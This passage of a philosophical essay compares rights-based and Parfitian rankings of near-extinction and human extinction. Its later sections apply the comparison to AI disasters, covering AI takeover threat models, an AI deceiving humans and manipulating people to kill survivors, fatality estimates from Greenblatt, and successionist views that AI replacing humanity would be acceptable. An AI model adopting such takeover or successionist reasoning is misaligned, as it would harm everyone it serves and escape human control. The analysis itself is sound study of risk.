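With 800 billion future people, about a hundred decisions not to have a child would be as serious as a murder, before we consider the parents' reasons. That is very hard to believe. With 80 quadrillion, each future person's claim can be so weak that almost any reason a couple might have for not having a child would outweigh it, and the second step, from 99 percent death to extinction, would still be the greater one. So if the future is long enough, it seems that Beard and Kaczmarek can support Parfit's ranking without a serious duty to have children.

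But this works only if we may add up an enormous number of tiny claims until they outweigh 7.84 billion killings. Scanlon's example of Jones in the transmitter room was supposed to show that we may not. Under limited aggregation, a claim one ten-millionth as strong as the claim not to be killed would surely be too weak to count against it. Each claim to exist would have to be much stronger to count, and then it would be harder to explain why a couple may ignore it.

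## Should a rights theorist change the ranking or accept it?

Beard and Kaczmarek defend claims to exist, but if humanity dies out, the people who would hold those claims never live, and many rights theorists will not accept a claim without a holder. These theorists could look for extra claims among people who do exist or once did. They could also explain what is bad about extinction without using rights, or agree that the step from peace to 99 percent death is greater than the step from there to extinction.

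### How much would extinction have to add?

If we count only killings, the step from peace to 99 percent death adds 7.92 billion and the step from there to extinction adds 80 million. Suppose extinction also involves a further wrong that the smaller war does not, and that this wrong weighs as much as X killings. The second step is then equivalent to 80 million + X killings, which is greater than the first if X is more than 7.84 billion, or 98 percent of the world's population.

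The threshold is this high because Parfit's smaller war kills so many people. If it killed a fraction f of the population, the further wrong would have to outweigh the killing of a fraction 2f − 1. With the 80 percent that Schubert and colleagues used in their surveys, that fraction is 60 percent, or 4.8 billion killings. With 50 percent, any further wrong would be enough.

An X just above the threshold makes the second step only slightly greater than the first, but Parfit thought it was *very much* greater. For the second step to be ten times as great as the first, X would have to be more than 79.12 billion, or almost ten killings for every person alive.

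The further wrong also has to be special to extinction. If the smaller war already does a share s of it, the steps become:

First step = 7.92 billion + sX

Second step = 80 million + (1 − s)X

When s is a quarter, X has to be more than 15.68 billion. When s is a half or more, no value of X is large enough, because the smaller war involves at least as much of the further wrong as extinction adds.

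### Wronging the dead

Kaczmarek and Beard also argue, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, that letting humanity end would wrong the forebears who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, even if everyone alive agreed to it. Doing so would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. If this is right, Feinberg missed some possible complainants when he imagined a world that freely chooses to have no more children.

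Their main example is a liver transplant. Jeff is very sick, through no fault of his own, and a stranger, Michael, gives him part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting what he gave. Kaczmarek and Beard generalise that if someone makes a great sacrifice that duty does not require, and reasonably expects it to let another person achieve a greater good, the other person wrongs her by failing to promote that good.

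Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that it isn't clear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also denies that people can betray a trust they never agreed to. If you give your neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, and they redo their kitchen instead, she thinks they haven't betrayed you. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, reply that the neighbours have betrayed your trust but may be justified, since giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own. They also say a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so they don't need a point at which its benefits are fully realised.

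Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes people benefit from coming into existence with good lives. Kaczmarek and Beard admit that they assume this, but say we would be protecting the future for the sake of the people who made the sacrifices, not those who would be born. They also point to our gratitude to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who disobeyed military orders during false alarms to prevent nuclear weapons from being fired. Many people now alive would never have been born after a nuclear war, so they can't be grateful for being better off than they would have been. Perhaps they are grateful because existing is good for them, though they could also just be glad that something terrible didn't happen.

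#### How many of the dead have a claim?

Even if Kaczmarek and Beard are right, their argument doesn't establish how much the claims of the dead weigh. According to the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, when just under 8 billion were alive. Our World in Data cites the same demographers' figure of 109 billion dead. If all of the dead had a claim against extinction, each claim would need to weigh more than 7.2 percent as much as a killing to make the step from 99 percent death to extinction the greater one.

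The estimate of 117 billion is very uncertain. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* starts its calculation 50,000 years ago instead of about 200,000 and gives just over 93 billion births. A cruder method devised by school pupils gives more than 140 billion from the same data. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), a personal project, gives a median estimate of 66 billion. Its author found no documented population with a sustained life expectancy as low as the 10 to 12 years that the Population Reference Bureau assumes for most of history. That criticism seems fair, although the project's own figures for the period before farming are mostly guesses by an AI model.

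| People ever born | People who have died | Weight each claim needs if all the dead have one | Weight each claim needs if one in ten has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 billion | 132 billion | 5.9% of a killing | 59% |
| 117 billion | 109 billion | 7.2% | 72% |
| 93 billion | 85 billion | 9.2% | 92% |
| 66 billion | 57 billion | 14% | 137% |

The share of the dead who have a claim matters more than the estimate of how many people have died. Perhaps half of all children in earlier times died before they were five, without making sacrifices for posterity. Many adults made sacrifices for their own children, but Kaczmarek and Beard require a great sacrifice that goes beyond duty, and feeding your children usually doesn't go beyond duty. One in ten may well be too high. If only one in a hundred of the 109 billion dead has a claim, each claim has to weigh more than seven killings.

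A rights theorist could give all the dead a claim by appealing to something other than sacrifice. The German philosopher Günther Anders thought extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who has ever lived, after which it would be as if they had never existed. But nearly all of them have already been forgotten. If they had a claim to be remembered, we violated it long ago, and extinction would add very little to the violation.

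The claims of people who did make sacrifices may also be weaker than they seem. A soldier who died in 1944 so that others could live in freedom has already benefited later generations for 80 years. Extinction would end those benefits, but it wouldn't make his death pointless. The smaller war would also make his sacrifice less worthwhile, since it might kill all his grandchildren. Because Kaczmarek and Beard think a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, they seem committed to saying that this war wrongs him too. That would make s greater than zero and raise the threshold.

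Making these claims heavy enough creates a further problem. In Feinberg's childless world nobody kills anyone, but the forebears lose just as much of what they hoped for. If their claims weigh as much as 7.84 billion killings, everyone's free decision to have no children is about 99 percent as grave as the war that kills 99 percent of people. Kaczmarek and Beard could answer that the dead may not demand a greater sacrifice from us than they made, so some people would be justified in remaining childless, while people who start a nuclear war have no such excuse. But this answer makes the gravity of extinction depend on how much people would have to sacrifice to prevent it, as well as on what the dead have lost.

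More modest claims would still make a difference. Suppose that one in a hundred of the dead has a claim worth a tenth of a killing. Together these claims weigh as much as 109 million killings, which raises the second step from 80 million to 189 million. The first step is still 42 times as great, but the claims make a larger difference in the case of the aggressor who kills the last survivors of a natural disaster. If only 800,000 people survive the disaster, his wrong weighs as much as almost 110 million killings, instead of 800,000. So the argument gives a rights theorist a good reason to treat the murder of the last people on Earth as much worse than the same number of murders in a crowded world.

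### What the living have at stake

Living people might have claims against extinction besides the claim not to be killed. Finneron-Burns (2017) argues in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* that a contractualist like Scanlon can use only two of four reasons for thinking extinction wrong, namely the pain and death of existing people and the psychological traumas they would suffer. The two reasons a contractualist cannot use are the prevention of future births and the loss of rational life and civilisation.

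Her list excludes an interest that many people seem to have in humanity carrying on after they die. Extinction would frustrate this interest even for someone who died without knowing that nobody else would survive. All 8 billion people might have it, including those the smaller war would kill. But it would have to weigh almost as much as being killed, as would the despair of victims who know that nobody will outlive them. Some people would give their lives to save humanity, so perhaps they care about it this much. It is less plausible that everyone does, or that caring this much about something gives a person an equally strong claim against others. Limiting the interest to the people who die in the second step doesn't help, since there are so few of them.

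Suppose everyone alive has an interest in humanity's survival that weighs a tenth as much as a killing, and one in ten of the dead has a claim of the same weight. The living then add 800 million to the second step and the dead add 1.09 billion, bringing its total to 1.97 billion. These assumptions are generous to both groups, but the first step is still about four times as great. Someone who allows only limited aggregation might also say that claims this weak don't count against killings at all.

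### Reasons that belong to nobody

A rights theorist could say that there is a reason to prevent extinction that isn't owed to anyone, rather than look for people whom extinction wrongs. Raz's distinction between duties and other reasons leaves room for this. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. The important difference seems to be that others will survive them. Some philosophers think this matters because of the number of flourishing lives still to come. Others, such as Johann Frick, think humanity itself is valuable and we should conserve it.

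For Frick, this value depends on more than how long the species lasts. He imagines a world in which each generation vanishes without trace before the next is born. The species would survive, but without a sense of history, cultural traditions or relationships between parents and children, much of what we value about it would be gone.

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops a different idea, that extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business unfinished. He contrasts this with the view that extinction is bad because of the welfare it would prevent. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, reads Knutzen as holding that further cultural developments would make human history more "collectively meaningful". Masny objects that if the meaning of a history works like the meaning of a person's life, our reasons to prevent extinction differ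 substantially from the ones Knutzen gives.

Either kind of reason could produce Parfit's ranking if it were strong enough. Suppose the end of humanity is as bad as 800 billion killings, apart from any wrong to anyone. This table shows the two steps with and without that extra badness, and also if an asteroid causes the deaths instead of a war:

| What causes the deaths and what counts | First step | Second step |
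|---|---|---|
| War, counting only rights violations | 7.92 billion | 80 million |
| War, counting rights violations and the end of humanity | 7.92 billion | 800.08 billion |
| Asteroid, counting rights violations and the end of humanity | 0 | 800 billion |

In the middle row, the second step is about 101 times the first, but rights violations account for only one part in 10,000 of the second step. In the bottom row, there are no violations. So rights hardly explain why the second step is greater.

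A theorist who agrees with Feinberg that not everything bad violates a right can accept the ranking. They can use rights to say how gravely the people who start a war wrong others, and other values to say how bad human extinction would be. On this approach, Parfit's view of the outcomes and the counting view of the wrongs could both be correct.

Only some of these values depend on the survivors of the smaller war recovering. If humanity is worth conserving, 80 million survivors preserve at least part of that value even if they never regain industry. If what matters is finishing science or achieving world peace, the survivors have to recover enough to make progress again. Frick's example also suggests that a war could destroy much of humanity's value by breaking the link between generations, even if the species survived.

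It is much harder to say how much these values weigh. The figure of 800 billion was only an illustration, and we can believe that humanity is worth conserving without knowing whether losing it is worse than a hundred killings or a trillion. *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) raises another difficulty. It argues against giving humanity's existence a value beyond the welfare of future lives, on the ground that such views inevitably lead to conflicts. A conflict might arise if the only way for humanity to survive were for all later people to suffer constantly. Someone who gives humanity's survival an enormous value of its own might have to say that it should survive anyway.

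### Accepting the ranking

The simplest response to Parfit is to deny that humanity's absence after the last death is an additional loss. The philosopher Émile Torres calls this an *equivalence view*, because it equates the badness of extinction with the badness of how it comes about, through suffering and early death. On a *further-loss view*, humanity's absence afterwards makes extinction worse.

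Torres draws the difference as a graph of a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. Its badness rises steadily with the number of deaths until everyone is dead. On the equivalence view the line then levels off, and on a further-loss view it suddenly jumps. Parfit's jump would go a long way off the top of the page. Here is how the graph might look in numbers, if each death counts as 1 and the further loss is worth 800 billion deaths:

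| Point in the catastrophe | Equivalence view | Further-loss view |
|---|---|---|
| Half of humanity is dead | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| 99 percent are dead | 7.92 billion | 7.92 billion |
| The last person has died | 8 billion | 808 billion |

Torres also describes pro-extinctionists, who think it would be better if humanity no longer existed. In their view, any harm in extinction ends with the last death, though most of them still condemn killing people to bring it about.

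The equivalence view differs slightly from the counting view. Someone who counts rights violations gives an asteroid a score of zero, while an equivalence theorist counts the suffering and early deaths it causes. But the two theorists agree about a freely chosen childless world, and they rank Parfit's steps the same way if we set aside differences in suffering.

A rights theorist can accept this ranking and still take extinction seriously. Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, wants strong efforts to prevent catastrophes that could end humanity because the suffering and loss of life would be immense. People are bad at feeling how large such numbers are. The difference between 3 and 4 deaths in a murder spree feels much bigger than the difference between 1,984,723 and 1,984,724 deaths in a war, though both differences are one death.

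Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, criticises the article in which Torres applies these categories to extinction caused by AI. He objects that Torres did not properly review philosophers' work before claiming that they lack a robust framework for the question. He cites two Google Scholar searches that returned 259 and 174 results, but he searched for terms about artificial superintelligence, ethics and theoretical frameworks, so many of the results may not address why extinction is bad. He also disputes Torres's use of the word "eugenics", partly in defence of a paper he co-wrote.

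Vilaça's better point is that the criteria for choosing the three main positions are unclear. Kaczmarek and Beard's argument shows why this matters. They think even a painless, voluntary extinction would be wrong, which sounds like a further-loss view, but on their account it wrongs people who once lived. So a theorist can accept a further loss and still hold that every wrong needs a victim. Vilaça doesn't challenge the contrast between a line that levels off and one that jumps, and he allows that Torres's overview may be useful as an introduction.

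#### Does the Repugnant Conclusion help?

An equivalence theorist can point out that the total view, which supports Parfit's ranking for utilitarians, implies what Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*, which he found very hard to accept. For any population of people with excellent lives, the total view ranks some much larger population higher, even if everyone in it has a life barely worth living. For example, if 10 billion people each have wellbeing of 100, the total is 1 trillion, so the total view ranks any population of more than 1 trillion people with wellbeing of 1 higher.

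The total view might rank Parfit's war that kills 99 percent above peace. Suppose peace leads to 800 billion later lives, each with wellbeing of 100, while the war's survivors have 100 trillion descendants, each with wellbeing of 1. The later lives contain 80 trillion units of wellbeing after peace and 100 trillion after the war. The war's 7.92 billion deaths subtract less than 1 trillion units, even if each victim loses a whole life worth 100. So the total view ranks the war above peace, although it kills almost everyone and the survivors' descendants have lives barely worth living.

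Rejecting the total view isn't enough, however. Parfit gave a version of the problem in which human history could end early. In one possible future, 10 billion people at a time have extremely good lives for 2,000 years, until a hotter Sun kills everyone. In another, those 2,000 years go even better, and people then survive the scorching of the Earth's surface by living in deep caves for many thousands of years. Life in the caves is much poorer, but still worth living. It is hard to believe that the added years in the caves make the second history worse.

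Parfit then imagined a series of changes. In the first, people on the surface lose a little and the same number of people in the caves gain much more. Later changes spread the losses and gains over longer periods. Each change seems an improvement, but by the end everyone in history has a life only slightly better than life in the original caves. If each change really is an improvement, this long and dreary history is better than the short and excellent one.

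This argument requires that extra people don't make the world worse, not that they make it better. Many equivalence theorists would accept that weaker assumption, so they too have to find a mistake elsewhere, perhaps in one of the later changes or in the assumption that all these outcomes can be ranked in a single order from worst to best. The Repugnant Conclusion is therefore a strong objection to one of Parfit's grounds for his ranking, but a much weaker argument for the equivalence view.

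Ten pages before he compared the two wars, Parfit wrote that he had failed to find a theory of beneficence that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and solves the related puzzles, including the non-identity problem, though he thought others could succeed. Until they do, a rights theorist can reasonably refuse to give up a well-supported theory just because it conflicts with a claim about extinction that Parfit couldn't fit into a satisfactory theory of his own. But this doesn't show that his claim was false, since we can be more confident that one outcome is worse than another than we are of any theory that explains why.

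#### What acceptance leaves unexplained

The equivalence view has the same problem with the last survivors as the counting view, because it implies that killing them in their sleep is no worse than killing the same number of people in their sleep in a crowded world. The claims of the dead could explain why killing the last survivors is worse, but anyone who appeals to them has accepted that more is at stake than suffering and early death.

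The objection from the Repugnant Conclusion also fails against Parfit's other reason for his ranking. People who value the highest achievements in science, art and moral progress can prefer a small number of excellent lives to a vast number of barely worthwhile ones, and still think it would be terrible if humanity ended before its best work.

An equivalence theorist could reply that music has no value once there is nobody to hear it, so nobody loses anything when it stops. But this fits poorly with how people value things while they are alive. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something is closely connected to wanting it to last. Someone who claimed to love music but didn't care whether anyone would ever play it again would be hard to understand.

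Still, Parfit's ranking holds only if the loss of future achievements is worse than 7.84 billion deaths, and many people who love music and science would doubt that. They can reject both Parfit's ranking and the equivalence view, because the jump in Torres's graph can be any size. If the loss of future achievements is as bad as a billion deaths, the step from 99 percent death to extinction is as bad as 1.08 billion deaths. The step from peace to 99 percent death is then about seven times as great, rather than 99 times as it is on the equivalence view.

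## How do the two rankings apply to disasters caused by AI?

Nobody takes humanity's place in Parfit's wars. An AI system that killed everyone might survive its victims, and it might go on to create happy and inventive beings. It might also take control of the world without killing anyone. AI therefore adds two outcomes to the two that Parfit compared with peace:

- A, near-extinction: an AI-caused disaster kills 99 percent of people, and the survivors are free to rebuild.
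- B, empty extinction: AI kills everyone, and nothing of value follows.
- C, replacement: AI kills everyone, and its AI successors flourish.
- D, subjection: nobody dies, but humanity permanently loses control of its future to AI.

An AI system may not be able to have duties. If it can't, and no human is responsible either, an AI disaster violates no rights, just like an asteroid strike, and all four outcomes score zero on the counting view. But the people who build and release the system could be responsible. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian violates the pedestrian's rights without meaning to, and developers who knowingly release a dangerous system may also violate the rights of the people it kills.

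Some developers seem to know about the danger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Other developers may disagree with Hubinger's estimate, but such statements would make it hard for the companies to claim that nobody could have foreseen a disaster.

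### Ranking the four outcomes

Suppose somebody is responsible for every death, and a killing again has a weight of 1. On the counting view, near-extinction then scores 7.92 billion, and both empty extinction and replacement score 8 billion. What the AI does after the last human dies does not change the score, because nobody is left for it to wrong.

The score for subjection is 8 billion multiplied by the weight of the wrong done to each person, where being killed has a weight of 1. If losing control of humanity's future wrongs each living person a tenth as much as being killed, the total is 800 million. Subjection would be worse than near-extinction, which kills 99 percent of people, only if the weight were above 0.99. Most people would surely rather live under an AI's control than die, although that depends on what the AI does to them.

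Including later generations could change this. If 8 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a century, 80 million people are born each year. If each of them suffers a wrong with a weight of 0.1, the total wrong of subjection exceeds that of extinction after about 900 years. The takeover would affect who is born, so these people couldn't complain that it had made them worse off. They could complain about what the AI was doing to them, but only if an AI can have duties, since its developers would have died long before.

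To rank the outcomes on Parfit's grounds, we have to say how much of the future is lost in each. Take his utilitarian reason first. As before, L is the loss to people now alive if they all die, and the future under peace is worth 100L. Suppose also that:

- survivors of near-extinction have a 90 percent chance of recovering,
- the AI successors' lives are worth 90L in total,
- subjection destroys 95 percent of the future's value, and we ignore the harm to people now alive.

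| Outcome | Rights violations, measured in killings | Loss of happiness |
|---|---|---|
| A, near-extinction | 7.92 billion | 10.99L |
| B, empty extinction | 8 billion | 101L |
| C, replacement | 8 billion | 11L |
| D, subjection | 800 million | 95L |

In the right-hand column, empty extinction is about nine times as bad as near-extinction, and replacement is almost exactly as bad as near-extinction. Subjection kills nobody and is by far the least serious outcome in the middle column, but in the right-hand column it is nearly as bad as empty extinction.

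The figures for replacement and subjection are guesses, and small changes could reorder the table. If the AI successors' lives were worth more than 101L, a utilitarian would have to rank replacement above peace. If people under an AI's control lived nearly as well as they would have otherwise, subjection would cause a minor loss of happiness.

Parfit's other reason, the loss of future achievements, is harder to apply to AI successors. An AI could presumably complete a theory of physics, so someone who cares only that the theory exists would have little to regret. If an achievement needs a mind to appreciate it, the loss would depend on whether the AI was conscious. Moral progress is a more awkward case, since the community that continued it would exist because everyone else had been murdered.

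People who value humanity for its own sake, as Frick does, would rank replacement close to empty extinction. They can accept Parfit's ranking of the two wars without thinking that anything else could make up for the loss of human beings. We can't tell from Parfit's comparison whether he would have agreed with them, because in his wars all the losses occur together.

### Would AI successors make up for the loss?

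The word "extinction" hides this disagreement, because some philosophers count our intelligent descendants as human even if they are machines. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely used definition of an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An AI built on Earth is Earth-originating and presumably intelligent, so on a literal reading of this definition, its replacing humanity need not be an existential catastrophe.

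*The Paradox of Doom* gives humanity's subjection to an AI as an example of an existential catastrophe that humans survive. But the example holds only if the AI's success doesn't count as fulfilling the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. If it does count, an AI that enslaves humanity and fills the galaxy with happy machines has not curtailed that potential.

According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes used "x-risk" for threats to all Earth-originating intelligent life and "hx-risk" for threats to humans in particular. Replacement would be an hx-risk but not an x-risk.

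Some effective altruists argue that replacement is much less bad than empty extinction. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation on Earth, whereas AI systems could carry it on and spread it through the galaxy. A utilitarian who cares equally about all sentient beings has no reason to prefer human happiness to the same amount of machine happiness. They say a utilitarian who treats replacement as a loss on the scale of an asteroid strike must either show that AI successors would have much less valuable lives or admit to favouring the human species.

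They don't deny that killing everyone now alive would be terrible, but they argue that extinction may not involve the enormous further loss that makes preventing it so urgent for utilitarians.

Critics reply that an AI civilisation being as valuable as a human one is a strong claim that needs evidence. Nobody knows whether AI systems could be conscious, and even if they were, they might not care about the things that make human lives go well. The defenders say that, for all we know, the machines' lives could also be much better than ours.

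If this doubt means there is an even chance that the successors' lives are worth 100L or nothing, AI killing everyone has an expected loss of 51L. That is half the loss from empty extinction but more than four times the loss from near-extinction. A utilitarian would treat extinction by AI as no worse than near-extinction only if the successors' lives were worth at least about 90L on average. Doubt about AI consciousness therefore weakens the utilitarian case for preventing extinction but does not come close to removing it.

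Comparing replacement only with a future in which humans live alone also overlooks that surviving humans could create happy AI systems themselves. If they did, the value of the future under peace would already include those systems, and killing all the humans would add value only if the humans would have kept the number of happy machines down.

#### Who holds which view?

An article in AI Frontiers, which publishes commentary on AI, argues that utilitarians inside AI companies may be willing to risk extinction for the sake of happy machines. The article calls the belief that AI should replace humans "successionism" and describes two ways people arrive at it. Some are utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. Others are accelerationists, who want more intelligence, complexity and energy use, and regard superhuman AI as humanity's rightful heir. The article quotes the computer scientist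 Rich Sutton, who said of human extinction that "I think it would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back.

It also describes a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom about machines that could turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans can. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise in which the machines receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans keep 0.01 percent. A utilitarian could rank this almost as high as giving the machines everything, but for people now alive, the 0.01 percent is the difference between survival and death.

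The evidence that many developers hold successionist views is weak. AI Frontiers relies on the impressions of one Berkeley researcher, Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 percent of AI professionals would accept extinction because AI will be morally superior and about 5 percent because it will be fitter. The article also lists friendships, marriages and past jobs that connect senior staff at AI companies to effective altruism, but these connections show little about what the staff would do in a crisis. The article concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

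Its more serious argument applies even if nobody wants humans to die. Suppose the public votes to keep humans in charge of AI, and some developers think this will deprive trillions of future machines of happiness. They might release a system that can take control, hoping that humans will survive but accepting a risk that they won't. A utilitarian could object that the system might turn out badly, but that objection depends on the odds. A rights theorist would object that nobody is entitled to risk other people's lives to create new beings.

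If, as Feinberg thought, whatever has interests can have rights, a conscious AI could have a claim not to be tortured or destroyed. That claim wouldn't entitle it to kill anyone. Someone who thinks of rights as side constraints can give AI systems the same rights as people and still condemn replacing people with them, however happy the AI systems would be.

An equivalence theorist such as Torres reaches a similar verdict without appealing to rights. If humans die in the same way, replacement and empty extinction involve the same suffering and the same early deaths, so they are equally bad. Someone who counts only human wellbeing will agree that the two are equally bad, but may also count the lost future as part of the harm. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) takes roughly this approach, comparing AI futures by human welfare. Like Ord, Growiec and Prettner classify permanent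 subjection as an existential risk alongside extinction.

### A choice between two safety measures

The difference between the rankings could affect how a government spends its money. Suppose it can afford only one of two measures. The first would lower the chance of near-extinction by 1.02 percentage points, and the second would lower the chance of empty extinction by 1 point. Each measure would raise the chance of peace by as much as it lowers the chance of disaster.

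The first measure prevents 80.8 million expected deaths and the second prevents 80 million. Someone who counts killings should therefore choose the first, by a margin of 784,000. On Parfit's grounds, the same measures look like this if the future is worth 100L:

| Chance that survivors recover | Loss prevented by the first measure | Loss prevented by the second measure | Second divided by first |
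|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.010L | 1.01L | 100 |
| 90% | 0.112L | 1.01L | 9.0 |
| 50% | 0.520L | 1.01L | 1.9 |
| 10% | 0.928L | 1.01L | 1.1 |
| 0% | 1.030L | 1.01L | 0.98 |

The second measure is better unless the chance of recovery is below about 2 percent. Parfit's ranking of the two steps, as discussed earlier, fails once that chance falls to one half. The thresholds differ because anyone who thinks extinction is more than 2 percent worse than near-extinction should choose the second measure, whereas Parfit's ranking requires extinction to be more than twice as bad.

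A small change to the basic count can therefore change which measure a defender of rights prefers. The second measure is better if extinction involves a further wrong worth more than 78.4 million killings. Even the modest claims of the dead considered earlier exceed that threshold, since they are worth 109 million killings.

The choice becomes a real test of Parfit's ranking if the first measure lowers the chance of near-extinction by 2 points instead of 1.02. It then prevents 158.4 million expected deaths, 78.4 million more than the second. Someone should still choose the second measure only if extinction is more than twice as bad as near-extinction, that is, if the step from 99 percent death to extinction is greater than the step from peace to 99 percent death. The claim is harder to accept in this form because acting on it means letting tens of millions more people die in expectation.

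The choice also depends on which kind of extinction the second measure prevents. If it prevents replacement, in which everyone dies but the successors' lives are worth 90L, it saves only 0.110L. With a 90 percent chance of recovery, the original first measure saves 0.112L, so a utilitarian should very slightly prefer it. Someone who counts killings also prefers it, by the same margin as before, so the two rankings now barely disagree.

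The two rankings value shelters very differently. Suppose a network of shelters can't prevent an attack by AI, but has a 1 percent chance of saving 80 million people when everyone would otherwise die. That prevents 800,000 expected deaths, about 1 percent of what the government would prevent if it had the same chance of stopping the attack. If the survivors have a 90 percent chance of recovering, the shelters save 0.90L on the utilitarian sum, or 89 percent of what stopping the attack would save. Parfit's ranking therefore strongly supports building shelters, but only if the AI would not attack the people inside them.

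### Would AI kill nearly everyone or everyone?

If it would be easy for AI to kill billions of people but almost impossible for it to kill the last few million, governments could concentrate on preventing near-extinction whichever ranking they accept. Michael Vermeer, who led a 2025 study of this possibility at RAND, an American policy institute, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear weapons, diseases and climate change.

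RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that AI probably couldn't cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too widely scattered for the explosions to kill everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Some people would probably survive the nuclear winter too. Such a war would be much closer to Parfit's 99 percent death than to total extinction.

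The team worried more about diseases. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

In their view, ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But much more powerful greenhouse gases exist, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic humans make in a year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable.

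Vermeer says that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade humans to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. The last condition matters for Parfit's comparison. If an AI depends on human power stations and factories, it may stop working when society collapses, and the remaining people could rebuild. If it can keep itself going, the survivors have to recover in a world it still controls.

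Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that had taken control would have billions of years to finish killing humanity, and could do so by setting one part of the population against another or tricking a few people into building weapons. This is a good reply to the argument that humans are too numerous and scattered to kill quickly. It doesn't show that an AI would want to kill the survivors, but it does make near-extinction look less stable. If the AI stayed in power, the survivors might have almost no chance of recovery, and their descendants would face subjection or a delayed extinction.

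The most natural example of near-extinction with a good chance of recovery is therefore a disaster in which no AI ends up in charge. People might use AI to design a pathogen, for instance, or an AI might start a nuclear war and then lose the electricity it runs on.

#### How many people would die in a takeover?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written in the autumn of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers what would happen if AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of all living people would die on average, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent.

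Greenblatt argues that an AI would give up very little by keeping humans alive. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart, killing everyone as a side effect. Sparing humanity would probably delay it by less than a month and deprive it of well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. So even a very weak wish for humans to survive could be enough for it to spare them. He thinks such a wish is about 85 percent likely, either because the AI cares a little or because others would reward it for keeping us alive.

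He then allows for ways a weak wish could fail, such as impatience or a race between rival AIs, and estimates a 15 percent chance of extinction through industrial expansion. He adds about 4 percent for AIs that actively want to kill people and 5 percent for killing during the takeover itself. He calls his notes low-effort and the whole subject very speculative.

These guesses imply 4.1 billion expected deaths in a takeover. About 2 billion come from extinction and 2.1 billion from takeovers that leave survivors, so someone who counts killings would worry about the two outcomes almost equally.

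Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10 or 90 percent, because humans would lose control either way and the long-term future would probably be much worse. The arithmetic supports him if we care about the future. Suppose that subjection destroys 95 percent of a future worth 100L and that the AIs' own lives add nothing. Raising the chance of extinction from 25 to 90 percent then increases the expected loss from a takeover by less than 4 percent. But it increases the expected number of people killed by more than 80 percent, from 4.1 billion to about 7.5 billion.

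A permanent AI takeover would reverse the usual disagreement, because most of the future may already be lost. Whether the remaining people live or die would then matter more to someone who counts rights violations than to someone who cares mainly about the future.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks that an AI conflict would probably kill either relatively few people or everyone. People would fight machines that were boiling the oceans, and either they would stop the AI early or it would wipe them out as a threat. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. He adds that hospitals, armies and power grids limit the damage in a disaster until they fail, after which deaths can rise very fast.

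Levin puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills between 1 and 99 percent of people at only 8 percent. He gives 63 percent to fewer deaths and 29 percent to either extinction or the survival of a tiny remnant that the AI keeps as if in a zoo. If he is right, the choice between preventing near-extinction and preventing extinction will seldom arise. But the comparison with airliner crashes is weak support for his estimates, since a crash is over in seconds and passengers can't scatter across continents. His 29 percent also combines extinction with the survival of a few captives. The counting view ranks these two outcomes almost equally, but some of Parfit's supporters may not.

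#### What do forecasts of "doom" measure?

A forecast that combines catastrophe with extinction isn't enough to decide which measure to fund. Growiec and Prettner explain that "p(doom)" typically refers to the chance of human extinction this century, while Axios uses it for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Suppose experts agree on a 10 percent chance of "catastrophe". This could mean a 9 percent chance of near-extinction and a 1 percent chance of extinction, or the reverse. The second mixture involves less than 1 percent more expected deaths than the first, but if the survivors have a 90 percent chance of recovering and the future is worth 100L, its expected loss is 4.6 times as great.

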